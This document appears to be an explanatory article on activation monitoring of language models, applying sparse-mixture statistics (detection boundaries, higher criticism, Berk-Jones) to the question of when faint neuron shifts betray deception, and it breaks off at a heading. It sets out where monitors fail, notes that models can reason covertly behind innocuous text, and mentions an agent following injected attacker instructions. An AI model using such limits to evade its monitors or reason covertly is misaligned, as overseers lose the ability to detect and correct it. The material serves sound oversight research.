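# Detecting faint signs of unwanted behaviour spread over a few of a network's many neurons

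## What does it mean to detect a faint change in a few neurons?

Activation monitoring means reading the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it runs, in order to detect behaviour that its developers do not want, such as deceiving a user or making up facts. Most of the work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents. The unwanted behaviour may change only a few of the thousands of numbers, each by a small amount, and nobody may know in advance which ones. Statisticians have studied whether any test can detect changes like these since the 1990s, under the name of sparse mixtures, mostly with genetics, astronomy and signal processing in mind.

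A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a list of numbers for that token, the activation vector. A neuron, in the broad sense that suits monitoring, is any single measured coordinate inside the network, such as one entry of this vector, and its activation is the value it takes on a given token. (Engineers often keep the word for one particular kind of unit.)

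*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google monitors its Gemini models. The monitor takes the activation vectors from one layer in the middle of the network and turns them into a single score. If the score is above a threshold, the system can step in. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the scoring. By the researchers' estimate, their best monitors cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. These monitors are probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples of the behaviour, in this case requests for help with cyberattacks. The tests from the theory of sparse mixtures need no labelled examples of the behaviour, only reference data, meaning activations recorded on inputs that the developer takes to be harmless.

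More often, a monitor reads text. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body that tests new models before release, writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them, but that several of the properties that make this work are weakening. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) give a reason to look beyond text as well: a model can reason without writing the reasoning down, and can produce innocuous text while doing so.

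Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives a short proof that an ideal reader of everything the model has processed would learn nothing new from an activation, because the activation is a fixed function of that material. The reasons for using activations are practical. Reading them takes little computation, and a small classifier may find in them what it would need far more data or computing power to extract from the text.

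### Setting up the test

An activation vector holds one value for each of n neurons. Neurons differ in their usual level and spread, so the monitor first puts them on a common scale. For each neuron i, it subtracts the neuron's mean in the reference data from the new activation, then divides by the neuron's standard deviation to get X_i. An X_i of 2 means the activation is two standard deviations above that neuron's mean.

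Next, the monitor converts each reading into a p-value, the probability under normal behaviour of an activation at least as extreme as the one seen. If ordinary readings follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then p_i is the probability that a draw from N(0,1) exceeds X_i. A reading of 2 has a p-value of about 0.023, and a reading of 3 about 0.0013. These p-values are one-sided, so only upward movements count as suspicious. If the direction of the change is unknown, the monitor would use two-sided p-values, which are twice as large for the same upward reading. The statisticians David Donoho and Jiashun Jin showed that this choice does not change the theoretical limits of detection.

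The model that most of the theory uses comes from their paper. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, compare two accounts of the data:

H₀: every X_i follows N(0,1)

H₁: every X_i follows (1 − ε) N(0,1) + ε N(μ,1)

H₀ is the global null, the hypothesis that no neuron has shifted. Under H₁, m of the n neurons, a fraction ε = m/n, have shifted upward by μ standard deviations, and the rest behave as usual. Strictly, each neuron shifts independently with probability ε under H₁, so the number of shifted neurons varies a little around m. One problem Donoho and Jin had in mind was detecting covert radio traffic, where a few frequencies carry slightly more power than they should. The listener does not know which frequencies these are, and they may change from one period to the next. Detecting an unknown behaviour in a network is much the same problem,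 with neurons in place of frequencies.

Two more symbols make it possible to compare networks of different sizes. The sparsity exponent β satisfies m = n^(1−β), so a larger β means fewer shifted neurons. The strength r satisfies μ = √(2r log n), where log is the natural logarithm, so a larger r means a larger shift.

The running example is a layer of n = 4,096 neurons, a common width among open models with seven or eight billion parameters. In this layer, m = 16 neurons shift, or one in 256. Since 16 is the cube root of 4,096, β is 2/3. A shift of μ = 2 corresponds to r ≈ 0.24.

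A shift of two standard deviations would be worth investigating in a single neuron chosen in advance, but the monitor checks 4,096 neurons, and some will be far from their means by chance. The asymptotic formula puts the largest of n independent ordinary readings near √(2 log n), which is about 4.1 standard deviations for n = 4,096. This is a slight overestimate for a layer of that size. *A Sharp Lower-tail Bound for Gaussian Maxima with Application to Bootstrap Methods* (2018) cites the standard result that the expected maximum never exceeds √(2 log n), and a direct calculation gives a median of about 3.6. The largest of the 16 shifted readings is typically about 3.7. Roughly one harmless vector in three contains a reading at least that high, so the largest reading alone is weak evidence of a shift.

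Averaging does not help much either. The 16 shifts move the mean of the whole layer by 16 × 2 / 4,096, or about 0.008, while chance alone gives that mean a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, about 0.016. Whatever evidence there is must lie in the number of moderately high readings:

| Reading above | p-value below | Expected from the 4,080 ordinary neurons | Expected from the 16 shifted neurons (μ = 2) |
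|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 647 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 93 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

Further out, the shifted neurons make up a larger share of what remains, but there is less and less to count.

### Detecting, naming and explaining

An operator might want to know whether anything in the vector has changed, which neurons changed, or what behaviour changed them. The mixture model addresses only the first question. Detection can succeed even when the changed neurons can't be identified.

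In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2015) simulated a million readings, about 1,000 of which had a shift of 2. About 1,350 ordinary readings should exceed 3, and the shifted ones add nearly 160. The total is more than four standard deviations above what the global null predicts, so something has almost certainly changed. Yet only about one in ten of the readings above 3 belongs to a shifted coordinate, and the readings alone are not enough to identify which. In 100 simulated runs, Donoho and Jin's test statistic clearly separated the changed data from the unchanged data.

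The change is harder to detect in the running example. At the same cut-off, the 16 shifted neurons raise the expected count from 5.5 to 8. This is an excess of about one standard deviation, which occurs by chance quite often.

Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, worked out how much harder it is to name the shifted coordinates than to detect that some exist. They count an error for every shifted coordinate that a procedure misses and every ordinary one that it wrongly names. If r is below β, even the best procedure makes about m errors, as many as if it named nothing. If r is above β, a procedure can name most of the shifted coordinates, and if r is above (1 + √(1 − β))², it can name all of them. In the running example, the shift must be about 3.3 before a monitor can name most of the 16 neurons and about 6.4 before it can name them all. Detection becomes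 possible at about 1.7, on the detection boundary, the curve of strength against sparsity below which every test fails as n grows. At a shift of 2, a test may therefore detect the change but cannot locate it. All these figures describe the limit of very large n. With 4,096 neurons the transitions are gradual, and a shift slightly above 1.7 will often go undetected.

The p-values alone cannot explain the change. Rejecting the global null shows only that the activations differ from the reference data. If the reference data held no fiction, a request for a short story might lead to a rejection just as a lie would. Labelled examples help, but only to a degree. Natarajan and colleagues report that earlier deception probes often flagged fiction and role-play. They also looked for one probe that would work on ten deception datasets. The best had an average AUROC of 0.72, where AUROC is the probability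 that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, and 0.5 is guessing. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised this to 0.80, so "deception" seems to cover several behaviours with different signatures (the changes in activations that accompany them).

### False alarms and power

A detection test combines the n p-values into one number and raises an alarm when that number exceeds a threshold. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its power is the share of unwanted cases it catches. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a power figure means little without the false-alarm rate at which it was measured.

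A monitor for a widely used model needs a very low false-alarm rate. OpenAI reported more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). A monitor that checked one harmless response from each of a billion users would raise 50 million false alarms at the 5% rate customary in scientific papers, and a million at 0.1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of defences against attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, sets its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

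The rarer the unwanted behaviour, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose one response in 100,000 is deceptive, and a monitor catches 90% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million responses, it would catch about nine of the ten deceptive ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. That can be acceptable if an alarm triggers a second check that uses more compute, but not if it sends the response to a human reviewer or blocks it automatically.

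A monitor can perform well on average across alarm thresholds and still fail at one an operator would use. Gao tested an activation monitor on an AI agent exposed to malicious instructions hidden in the data it read. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, a measure that averages performance over all thresholds, most of which no operator would use. At a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the attacker's goal at least once in ten attempts. The sample was small, two short of the 40 cases Gao had required in advance, but it shows how much AUROC and the detection rate at a given threshold can differ.

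Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each of k independent checks has false-alarm rate p, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 5%, Gao gives a chance of 40% with ten checks and 64% with twenty. A language model produces a new activation vector for every token, so a long response offers hundreds of opportunities for a false alarm. Even within a single harmless vector, a monitor that flagged every neuron with a p-value below 0.05 would flag about 205 of the 4,096. The false-alarm rate that matters is therefore that of the combined decision, across all the neurons and checks that can trigger an intervention.

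Verifying a low false-alarm rate also takes many harmless cases. By the formula Gao uses, certifying a rate of 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, even if the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among them. Certifying a rate of 0.1% at the same confidence takes at least 2,995.

### What the mixture model takes for granted

The calculations above assume that each neuron's normal behaviour is known exactly. In practice the monitor has to estimate the means and standard deviations from reference data, and the bell curve is itself an assumption. Errors matter most far out in the tail. A reading above 4 should occur about once in 30,000 ordinary readings of a neuron, so a reference set of a few thousand inputs will usually contain none for that neuron, and the p-value of such a reading will depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

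The model also treats neurons as independent. Neurons in one layer respond to the same text, and their readings tend to rise and fall together. A harmless vector may therefore contain many more high readings than the model predicts, and the true false-alarm rate can differ from the stated one.

Finally, every shifted neuron moves by the same amount and in the same direction. A real signature may shift a few neurons a lot and many others only slightly, some up and some down. Uneven shifts can make detection easier. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, one that moves by 6 stands out, while three that each move by 2 do not, although the total shift is the same.

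## How large must the change be before any test can find it?

The size of the change needed depends on how many neurons shift. In theory, a single shifted neuron among the 4,096 in the running example has to move by about four standard deviations to be detectable, but 16 have to move by only about 1.7 each. Detection is difficult because the operator doesn't know which neurons have shifted. If the operator knew which 16 to add up, a shift of two standard deviations in each would put their total eight standard deviations above normal.

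### The detection boundary

A test's total error is its false-alarm rate plus its miss rate, the share of unwanted cases that it fails to catch. A test with a total error of 1 is no better than guessing. For example, a monitor that ignored the activations and flagged 30% of responses at random would have a false-alarm rate of 30% and a miss rate of 70%. As n grows with the sparsity exponent β and the strength r fixed, the two hypotheses "separate" if the best test's total error tends to 0, and "merge" if it tends to 1.

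Yuri Ingster proved where the change from one to the other occurs, and Jin later found the same result independently, as Donoho and Jin recount in their 2015 review. The hypotheses separate if r is above ρ*(β) and merge if r is below it, where

ρ*(β) = β − 1/2 for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

ρ*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for 3/4 < β < 1

This curve is the detection boundary. The case of a single shifted coordinate is older. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, trace it to Dobrushin's work on radar, where exactly one of n channels carries a signal, which must grow with n to stay detectable.

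To turn the boundary into a shift for the running example, multiply √r by √(2 log 4,096), which is about 4.08:

| Shifted neurons (m) | β | Shift needed to detect a change | Shift needed to name most of the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 32 | 0.58 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.9 |

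The last column comes from Jin and Ke's higher curve, r = β. The gap between the two columns widens as m grows, because additional shifted neurons add to the total evidence but do little to make any single neuron stand out.

The last row shows zero because of the scale used. The shift needed for 64 neurons grows more slowly than √(log n), so r tends to 0. In a layer of 4,096, each of the 64 would still have to move by about one standard deviation.

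### Where the curve comes from

Donoho and Jin explain the curve by counting high readings. They use a cut-off, expressed as a reading instead of a p-value, of √(2q log n) for some q between 0 and 1. The tail of the bell curve beyond x shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2), so an ordinary neuron exceeds the cut-off with probability of about n^(−q), ignoring factors that are powers of log n. On average, about n^(1−q) ordinary neurons exceed it, and the standard deviation of that count is about n^((1−q)/2).

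A shifted neuron starts √(2r log n) closer to the cut-off. If the cut-off is above μ, the neuron exceeds it with probability of about n^(−(√q − √r)²). There are n^(1−β) such neurons, so

expected excess ≈ n^(1 − β − (√q − √r)²)

expected excess ÷ standard deviation ≈ n^((1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)²)

If the exponent in the second line is positive, the excess eventually becomes much larger than the chance variation, and if it is negative, much smaller. We therefore choose the q that makes the exponent largest. Setting the derivative with respect to √q to zero gives √q = 2√r, or q = 4r, and the exponent becomes r − (β − 1/2). It is positive when r > β − 1/2, which is the first branch of the boundary.

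This solution needs q to be at most 1, so it holds only for r up to 1/4. The ordinary neurons produce less than one reading above √(2 log n) on average, so raising the cut-off further removes little chance variation and loses shifted neurons. For r above 1/4, the best choice is q = 1, where the exponent is 1 − β − (1 − √r)². The exponent is positive when √r > 1 − √(1 − β), which is the second branch. The branches meet at β = 3/4, which corresponds to eight neurons in the running example. With fewer than eight, the evidence lies among the very largest readings.

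For r below 1/4, the best cut-off, q = 4r, corresponds to a reading of 2μ. Shifted readings are most common around μ, but ordinary readings are common there too, so a higher cut-off works better. As the cut-off t rises, the excess shrinks roughly as e^(−(t−μ)²/2) and the chance variation as e^(−t²/4). Just above μ, the excess falls more slowly than the chance variation, so raising t improves the ratio of excess to chance variation. The two fall at the same rate when t = 2μ, and after that the excess falls faster.

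The cut-off does not have to be exact, which helps when μ is unknown. Donoho and Jin give the range of cut-offs at which the ratio grows with n. For 16 neurons with a shift of 2, that range begins at about 2.4.

### Why no test does better

Counting readings above a cut-off is only one kind of test, and a cleverer one might succeed below the curve. To rule this out, suppose the operator knows m and μ and lacks only the list of shifted neurons. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test then compares how probable the readings are under the two hypotheses. With ε = m/n, the ratio of the two probabilities is

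L = the product over all neurons of [1 − ε + ε e^(μX_i − μ²/2)]

On harmless data, L averages exactly 1. The smallest possible sum of the two error rates is 1 minus half the average of |L − 1| on harmless data. Cai and Wu give this identity in terms of the total variation distance, which equals half that average. If L is almost always close to 1, the readings are about equally probable under both hypotheses, and no test can tell the two apart.

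This happens whenever the variance of L on harmless data tends to zero. That variance equals (1 + ε²(e^(μ²) − 1))^n − 1. Since nε²e^(μ²) = n^(1 − 2β + 2r), it tends to zero as n grows whenever r < β − 1/2, which proves the first branch.

For β above 3/4, the variance of L can grow without bound even when every test fails, because it depends heavily on readings near 2μ. Such readings would make L enormous, but they almost never occur among n neurons. Cai and Wu instead use the Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is much less affected by rare large values of L. If H² is the squared distance for one neuron, the squared distance for n independent neurons is 2 − 2(1 − H²/2)^n. When H² shrinks faster than 1/n, the distance for the whole layer tends to 0 and every test fails. When H² shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the squared distance tends to its maximum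 of 2, and a test can distinguish the hypotheses with error tending to 0. Calculating H² for the mixture model gives both branches of the boundary.

The variance argument also sets limits for a layer of a given size. Collier, Comminges and Tsybakov (2015), in *Minimax estimation of linear and quadratic functionals on sparsity classes*, consider exactly m shifted neurons in random positions and show that the variance of L is at most

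V = (1 + (m/n)(e^(μ²) − 1))^m − 1

It follows, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that a test with false-alarm rate α has a power of at most α + √(α(1 − α)V). For 16 neurons out of 4,096, this gives:

| Shift of each neuron | Highest possible power at a 1% false-alarm rate | Highest possible power at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67 (on the boundary) | 13% | 4% |
| 2 | 45% | 14% |

These ceilings apply to every test of a single activation vector with independent neurons, even one designed for the correct m and μ. Practical tests will fall below them. A widely used model might require a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a monitor will miss at least 85% of cases in which 16 unknown neurons shift by 2, even though a shift of 2 is above the detection boundary.

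### How optimistic the boundary is for a real layer

Direct calculation shows why a shift of 2 is so hard to find. For 16 shifted neurons, the expected excess over the global null, in standard deviations of the count on harmless data, is:

| Readings above | Expected count on harmless data | Excess if μ = 2 | Excess if μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 93 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 3.0 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
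| 3.5 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| 4.0 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

With μ = 2, no cut-off raises the excess much above 1.1 standard deviations. The best cut-off is about 3.4, rather than the predicted 2μ = 4, because the derivation ignored logarithmic factors.

With μ = 3, by contrast, a harmless vector contains about one reading above 3.5, and the 16 shifted neurons add nearly five. The excess of 7 in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because standard deviations are a poor guide when so few readings are expected. The expected count there is 0.13, so a single reading from an unshifted neuron is enough to put the count more than two standard deviations above it.

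The boundary is optimistic because the exponent of n is small near it, so the excess grows slowly as n increases. For 16 neurons at μ = 2, the exponent is about 0.07. With β and r fixed at their present values, the layer would need tens of billions of neurons for the expected excess to reach three standard deviations.

Donoho and Jin calculated similar cases at β = 1/2, where any positive r is enough in theory. They compared the expected excess at a cut-off of 2μ with √(2 log log n), which is roughly the level that the largest standardised excess over all cut-offs reaches by chance. For r = 0.1, the expected excess is 2.8 at a million readings and 6.1 at ten billion, above the chance levels of 2.3 and 2.5. For r = 0.05, it is 1.6 and 2.3, below the chance level at both sizes. They left open whether the theory holds in practice for small samples.

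Donoho and Jin's 2015 review is more encouraging. They report that in numerical studies, the range of change sizes between nearly impossible and fairly reliable detection is comparatively narrow when the number of readings, n, is reasonably large, and narrows further as n grows. But their simulated example had a million readings. With 4,096 readings, the range is still wide enough to matter. If 16 neurons are affected, the theoretical limit is 1.7, but a clear excess appears only at around 3.

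When the change lies exactly on the curve, the choice of test begins to matter even in the limit. *Detectability of nonparametric signals* (2017) covers this case for higher criticism, a test that searches all cut-offs for the largest standardised excess. Higher criticism succeeds wherever the likelihood-ratio test does above the curve, without needing to know m or μ, but on the curve its power is no better than its false-alarm rate.

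### When many neurons shift

The monitor no longer has to search the tail once m exceeds √n, which is 64 neurons in the running example. If all the shifts are upward, it can add up the values across the whole layer. The sum moves by mμ and has a standard deviation of √n, so 256 neurons that each shift by 1 move it by four standard deviations. The smallest detectable shift is therefore of order √n/m. For a fixed β below 1/2, this tends to zero as n grows, so the formula μ = √(2r log n) is no longer useful here.

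If some neurons move up and others down, their shifts may cancel in the sum. Squaring the readings before adding them prevents this. The sum of squares rises by mμ² on average, with a standard deviation of √(2n) on harmless data, so the same 256 neurons produce an excess of 2.8 standard deviations. Squaring loses more sensitivity when the shifts are smaller. At 0.5 each, the plain sum moves by two standard deviations and the sum of squares by only 0.7. Knowing the direction of the change therefore helps a good deal in the dense case, but it doesn't affect the boundary in the sparse case. Higher criticism is also optimal for dense upward shifts, according to a result that *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) reviews.

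Ingster's theorem describes what happens along a sequence of growing layers with m = n^(1−β). Collier and colleagues give a result that holds for every n and m. They measure the change by its total squared shift, mμ² when all shifts are equal, and find that the amount needed is of the order of

m log(1 + n/m²) for m < √n

√n for m ≥ √n

"Of the order of" here means that, for any chosen error, there is a constant, the same for all n and m, such that a total squared shift of that constant times the rate is enough. Below some smaller constant times the rate, every test does almost as badly as guessing. The corresponding shift per neuron is of the order of √(log(1 + n/m²)) in the sparse case and n^(1/4)/√m in the dense case.

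The sparse rate is close to the boundary in the table. For β up to 3/4, the boundary in terms of the shift is exactly √(log(n/m²)). The rate has an extra 1 inside the logarithm, so it does not fall to zero at m = √n as the boundary does. The rate is 0.83 for 64 neurons and 1.68 for 16, where it almost equals the boundary. For a single neuron, the rate is 2.9 and the boundary is 4.1. The two results are compatible because the rate gives the required shift only up to a constant factor.

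The result also covers values of m that have the same limiting exponent β but require different shifts. At m = √n, β is 1/2 and the required shift does not grow with n. If m is smaller than √n by a power of log n, β still tends to 1/2, but the required shift grows as √(log log n).

For m below √n, the test that attains these rates keeps only the readings that exceed √(2 log(1 + n/m²)) in either direction, a threshold of 2.4 when m is 16. It squares each of these readings, subtracts the square's average on harmless data, and adds up the results. For larger m, it uses the squares of all the readings. In this form the operator has to supply m, and Collier and colleagues do not prove that the test reaches Ingster's boundary with the exact constant.

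Sparsity therefore stops helping once m reaches √n, as Kotekal and Gao (2021) point out in *Minimax rates for sparse signal detection under correlation*, which also extends the rates to correlated readings. In the running example, the total squared shift must be on the order of 64 whether 64 neurons share it or all 4,096 do.

### Unequal shifts and other distributions

Cai and Wu allow for unequal shifts by setting each one to √(2r log n) times a random factor, and find that the boundary depends on the largest value this factor can take. Suppose eight of the 16 neurons shift by 3 and the other eight by 1. In the limit of large n, only the larger shifts matter, because halving m leaves β unchanged. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, halving m does raise the required shift, from 1.7 to 2.0, but the eight larger shifts are still well above it.

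The spread of the affected neurons may change as well as their mean. Cai, Jeng and Jin, in *Optimal Detection of Heterogeneous and Heteroscedastic Mixtures*, worked out the boundary when affected readings follow N(μ, σ²), while ordinary readings keep a standard deviation of 1:

ρ*(β, σ) = (2 − σ²)(β − 1/2) if σ² < 2 and 1/2 < β ≤ 1 − σ²/4

ρ*(β, σ) = (1 − σ√(1 − β))² otherwise, or 0 if σ√(1 − β) is above 1

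A wider spread among the affected readings makes detection easier because more of them fall far into the tail. For 16 neurons, a σ of 1.5 lowers the required shift from 1.7 to about 0.5, while a σ of 0.5 raises it to 2.2. If σ is above 1.73, the change should be detectable even when the means do not shift.

A real layer is also far from this limit. With σ = 2 and no shift in the mean, the 16 neurons produce on average 0.64 readings above 3.5, while the rest of the layer produces about one.

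Cai and Wu also give a boundary for much more general distributions of ordinary and affected readings. The deciding quantity is the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable a reading is for an affected neuron than for an ordinary one. Suppose ordinary readings follow N(0,1) and this ratio is about n^(g(u)) at a reading of u√(2 log n). Under mild conditions, detection is possible for β up to

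β* = 1/2 + the largest value over u of [g(u) − u² + min(u², 1)/2]

or up to 1/2 if that largest value is negative. For equal shifts g(u) = 2u√r − r, and the formula reproduces Ingster's curve. When ordinary readings follow some other distribution, the theory evaluates the likelihood ratio at that distribution's own extreme quantiles.

The bell curve makes detection easier because more extreme readings give stronger evidence of a shift, so a high cut-off is useful. For a shift of 2, the likelihood ratio is about 7 at a reading of 2 and about 400 at a reading of 4. If ordinary readings instead follow a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, whose tails shrink much more slowly, the ratio stops growing at about 17, however extreme the reading. For 16 neurons with a shift of 2, the best cut-off then falls to about 1.7, below the shift itself, and the expected excess is less than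 0.8 standard deviations, so a change that was already hard to find under the bell curve is even harder to find.

These results all assume one number per neuron. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (Kotekal, 2021) extends Cai and Wu's approach to several measurements per unit, such as one neuron's activations on several tokens. The boundary then depends on how quickly large values of the likelihood ratio become improbable under normal behaviour. Reducing each neuron's measurements to one p-value can discard information, so a boundary calculated from those p-values may be higher than the true one.

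## How do Bonferroni, higher criticism and Berk-Jones work?

In class notes from 1976, the statistician John Tukey told a story that Donoho and Jin repeat. A young psychologist runs 250 significance tests and finds that 11 are significant at the 5% level. The psychologist is proud of this until a senior researcher points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's remedy was to score the whole collection by how far the number of significant results exceeds the number expected, in standard deviations:

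(11 − 12.5) / √(250 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ −0.4

Tukey took a score of 2 or more as a sign that the tests as a whole had found something. To reach that score, the psychologist would have needed 20 significant results. He called this second-level test higher criticism, then a popular term for a school of Biblical scholarship.

### The tests

Tukey's score uses a single cut-off, 0.05. A monitor's best cut-off depends on m and μ, which the operator doesn't know, so Donoho and Jin compute the score at every cut-off and keep the largest. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and write p_(i) for the i-th. With the cut-off at p_(i), there are i small p-values where chance predicts n p_(i), so the higher criticism statistic is

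HC = the largest value, over i from 1 to n/2, of (i − n p_(i)) / √(n p_(i) (1 − p_(i)))

Cut-offs between two p-values can be skipped, because the count stays the same there while the expected number rises. Most of the computation is sorting, which takes little time for a few thousand neurons.

The modified form, which Donoho and Jin often recommend, skips every cut-off at or below 1/n, which is about 0.00024 in a layer of 4,096 neurons. P-values smaller than this still add to the counts at higher cut-offs.

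The Bonferroni test uses only the smallest p-value, p_(1). For a false-alarm rate of α, it raises an alarm if p_(1) is below α/n. With 4,096 neurons and a rate of 1%, a reading has to exceed about 4.6 to raise an alarm.

Berk-Jones searches the same cut-offs as higher criticism but scores each count differently. Under the global null, each neuron's p-value falls below a cut-off v with probability v, so the number of small p-values follows a binomial distribution. Suppose the observed share, u, is larger than v. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the observed count would be if each neuron's chance were u with how probable it is when the chance is v. The logarithm of this ratio is n K(u, v), where

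K(u, v) = u log(u/v) + (1 − u) log((1 − u)/(1 − v))

The test is one-sided, so K counts as zero when u is no larger than v. The statistic is

BJ = the largest value, over i from 1 to n/2, of √(2n K(i/n, p_(i)))

The factor of 2 and the square root put the result on roughly the same scale as a number of standard deviations.

### A layer of 1,000 neurons

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 neurons and finds 25 p-values below 0.01, the largest of them only just below. The smallest is 0.0004, and no other cut-off gives a higher score. Chance predicts 10 p-values below 0.01, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.15. The higher criticism term is therefore

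(25 − 10) / 3.15 ≈ 4.8

For Berk-Jones, the log-likelihood ratio is

25 log(25/10) + 975 log(975/990) ≈ 22.9 − 14.9 = 8.0

and √(2 × 8.0) is 4.0. The modified test also scores 4.8, because 0.01 is well above 1/n. Li and Siegmund (2015), in *Higher criticism*, give the alarm thresholds for the three searching tests at a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| Test | Value in the example | Alarm threshold | Alarm? |
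|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | smallest p-value 0.0004 | below 0.00001 | no |
| Higher criticism | 4.8 | 10.0 | no |
| Modified higher criticism | 4.8 | 3.94 | yes |
| Berk-Jones | 4.0 | 3.50 | yes |

Bonferroni fails here because the smallest p-value is 40 times its threshold. About a third of harmless vectors contain a p-value that small. The evidence lies in the 25 moderately small p-values, and Bonferroni uses only the smallest of them.

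Plain higher criticism takes them into account and gives the same score as the modified form. It fails because its threshold is so high, and Donoho and Jin's analysis of the first term, i = 1, explains why. On harmless data, n p_(1) behaves like an exponential random variable E with mean 1, so the first term is about 1/√E − √E. This exceeds a large value t with probability about 1/t². For t = 10 that is 1%, so the smallest p-value alone accounts for nearly all the allowed false alarms.

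The first term in plain higher criticism reaches 10 when the smallest p-value is about 0.0000098, almost exactly Bonferroni's limit of 0.00001. At this false-alarm rate, plain higher criticism is close to a Bonferroni test with a very demanding extra rule for the other p-values. To raise an alarm based on the number of p-values below 0.01, it needs 42, while the modified test and Berk-Jones need 23.

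Standard deviations are a poor guide to such small counts, as three possible results in a layer of 1,000 show:

| Cut-off | Expected | Observed | Higher criticism term | Berk-Jones term | Chance of at least this many in a harmless vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 130 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1 in 750 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 25 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 1 | 9.9 | 2.7 | 1 in 100 |

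Higher criticism gives its highest score to the least surprising result, while Berk-Jones ranks the three correctly. Walther (2011), in *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures*, traces this difference to the tails of the scores' distributions. On harmless data, large values of the log-likelihood ratio, which Berk-Jones uses, are exponentially rare at every cut-off. The standardised counts used by higher criticism have much heavier tails at small cut-offs, so it in effect gives those cut-offs more weight.

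That extra weight is useful when only one neuron shifts. In a layer of 1,000, a single reading of about 4.3 raises an alarm with Bonferroni or plain higher criticism, but Berk-Jones needs about 4.8. Modified higher criticism can't raise an alarm on one neuron, however extreme its reading. Just above its cut-off of 1/n, the number of p-values expected by chance is one, with a standard deviation of one, so a score of 3.94 takes at least five p-values. Li and Fithian (2020) also describe the modified test as essentially powerless when the change consists of one or two extremely large shifts, in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*.

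### A family of tests

Higher criticism and Berk-Jones are two ways of measuring the distance between an observed share u and an expected share v. Jager and Wellner (2007), in *Goodness-of-fit tests via phi-divergences*, place both in a family with one parameter, s:

K_s(u, v) = [1 − u^s v^(1−s) − (1 − u)^s (1 − v)^(1−s)] / [s(1 − s)]

At s = 0 and s = 1, where the denominator vanishes, the limit of the formula applies. Each member searches the cut-offs for the largest K_s. The table shows √(2n K_s) for the example above, with 25 p-values below 0.01 where chance predicts 10:

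| s | Test | Term in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Higher criticism | 4.8 |
| 1 | Berk-Jones | 4.0 |
| 1/2 | Hellinger distance | 3.7 |
| 0 | Reversed Berk-Jones (u and v change places) | 3.5 |
| −1 | Studentised higher criticism (standard deviation taken from the observed count) | 3.0 |

Each member of the family has its own alarm threshold, so a higher term does not necessarily make a test more sensitive. Sensitivity depends on how the test divides its false alarms among the ranks i. *Goodness of fit tests in terms of local levels* (2016) calculates, for two-sided tests of 1,000 p-values, the probability that the p-value at each rank crosses its limit on harmless data. Among seven members of the family, these probabilities vary most from rank to rank for higher criticism and least for Berk-Jones.

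Walther's average likelihood ratio takes a weighted average over the cut-offs where the other tests take a maximum. Let LR_i be the likelihood ratio at the i-th p-value, which is e to the power n K(i/n, p_(i)), or 1 if there is no excess. Then

ALR = ½ LR_1 + ½ × the sum, over i from 2 to n/2, of LR_i / (i log(n/3))

The weights are based on where the evidence should lie if every β between 1/2 and 1 is equally plausible. For β of 3/4 or more, the best evidence is near the smallest p-value, so LR_1 gets half the weight. For smaller β, the best cut-off for a change near the detection boundary is n^(−4(β − 1/2)), so spreading β evenly from 1/2 to 3/4 gives the cut-offs weights proportional to 1/i.

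In the example, LR_25 is about 3,000, and after weighting it contributes about 10 to the average. The alarm threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 6 by Walther's approximation, so this term alone would trigger an alarm.

### What each test can reach

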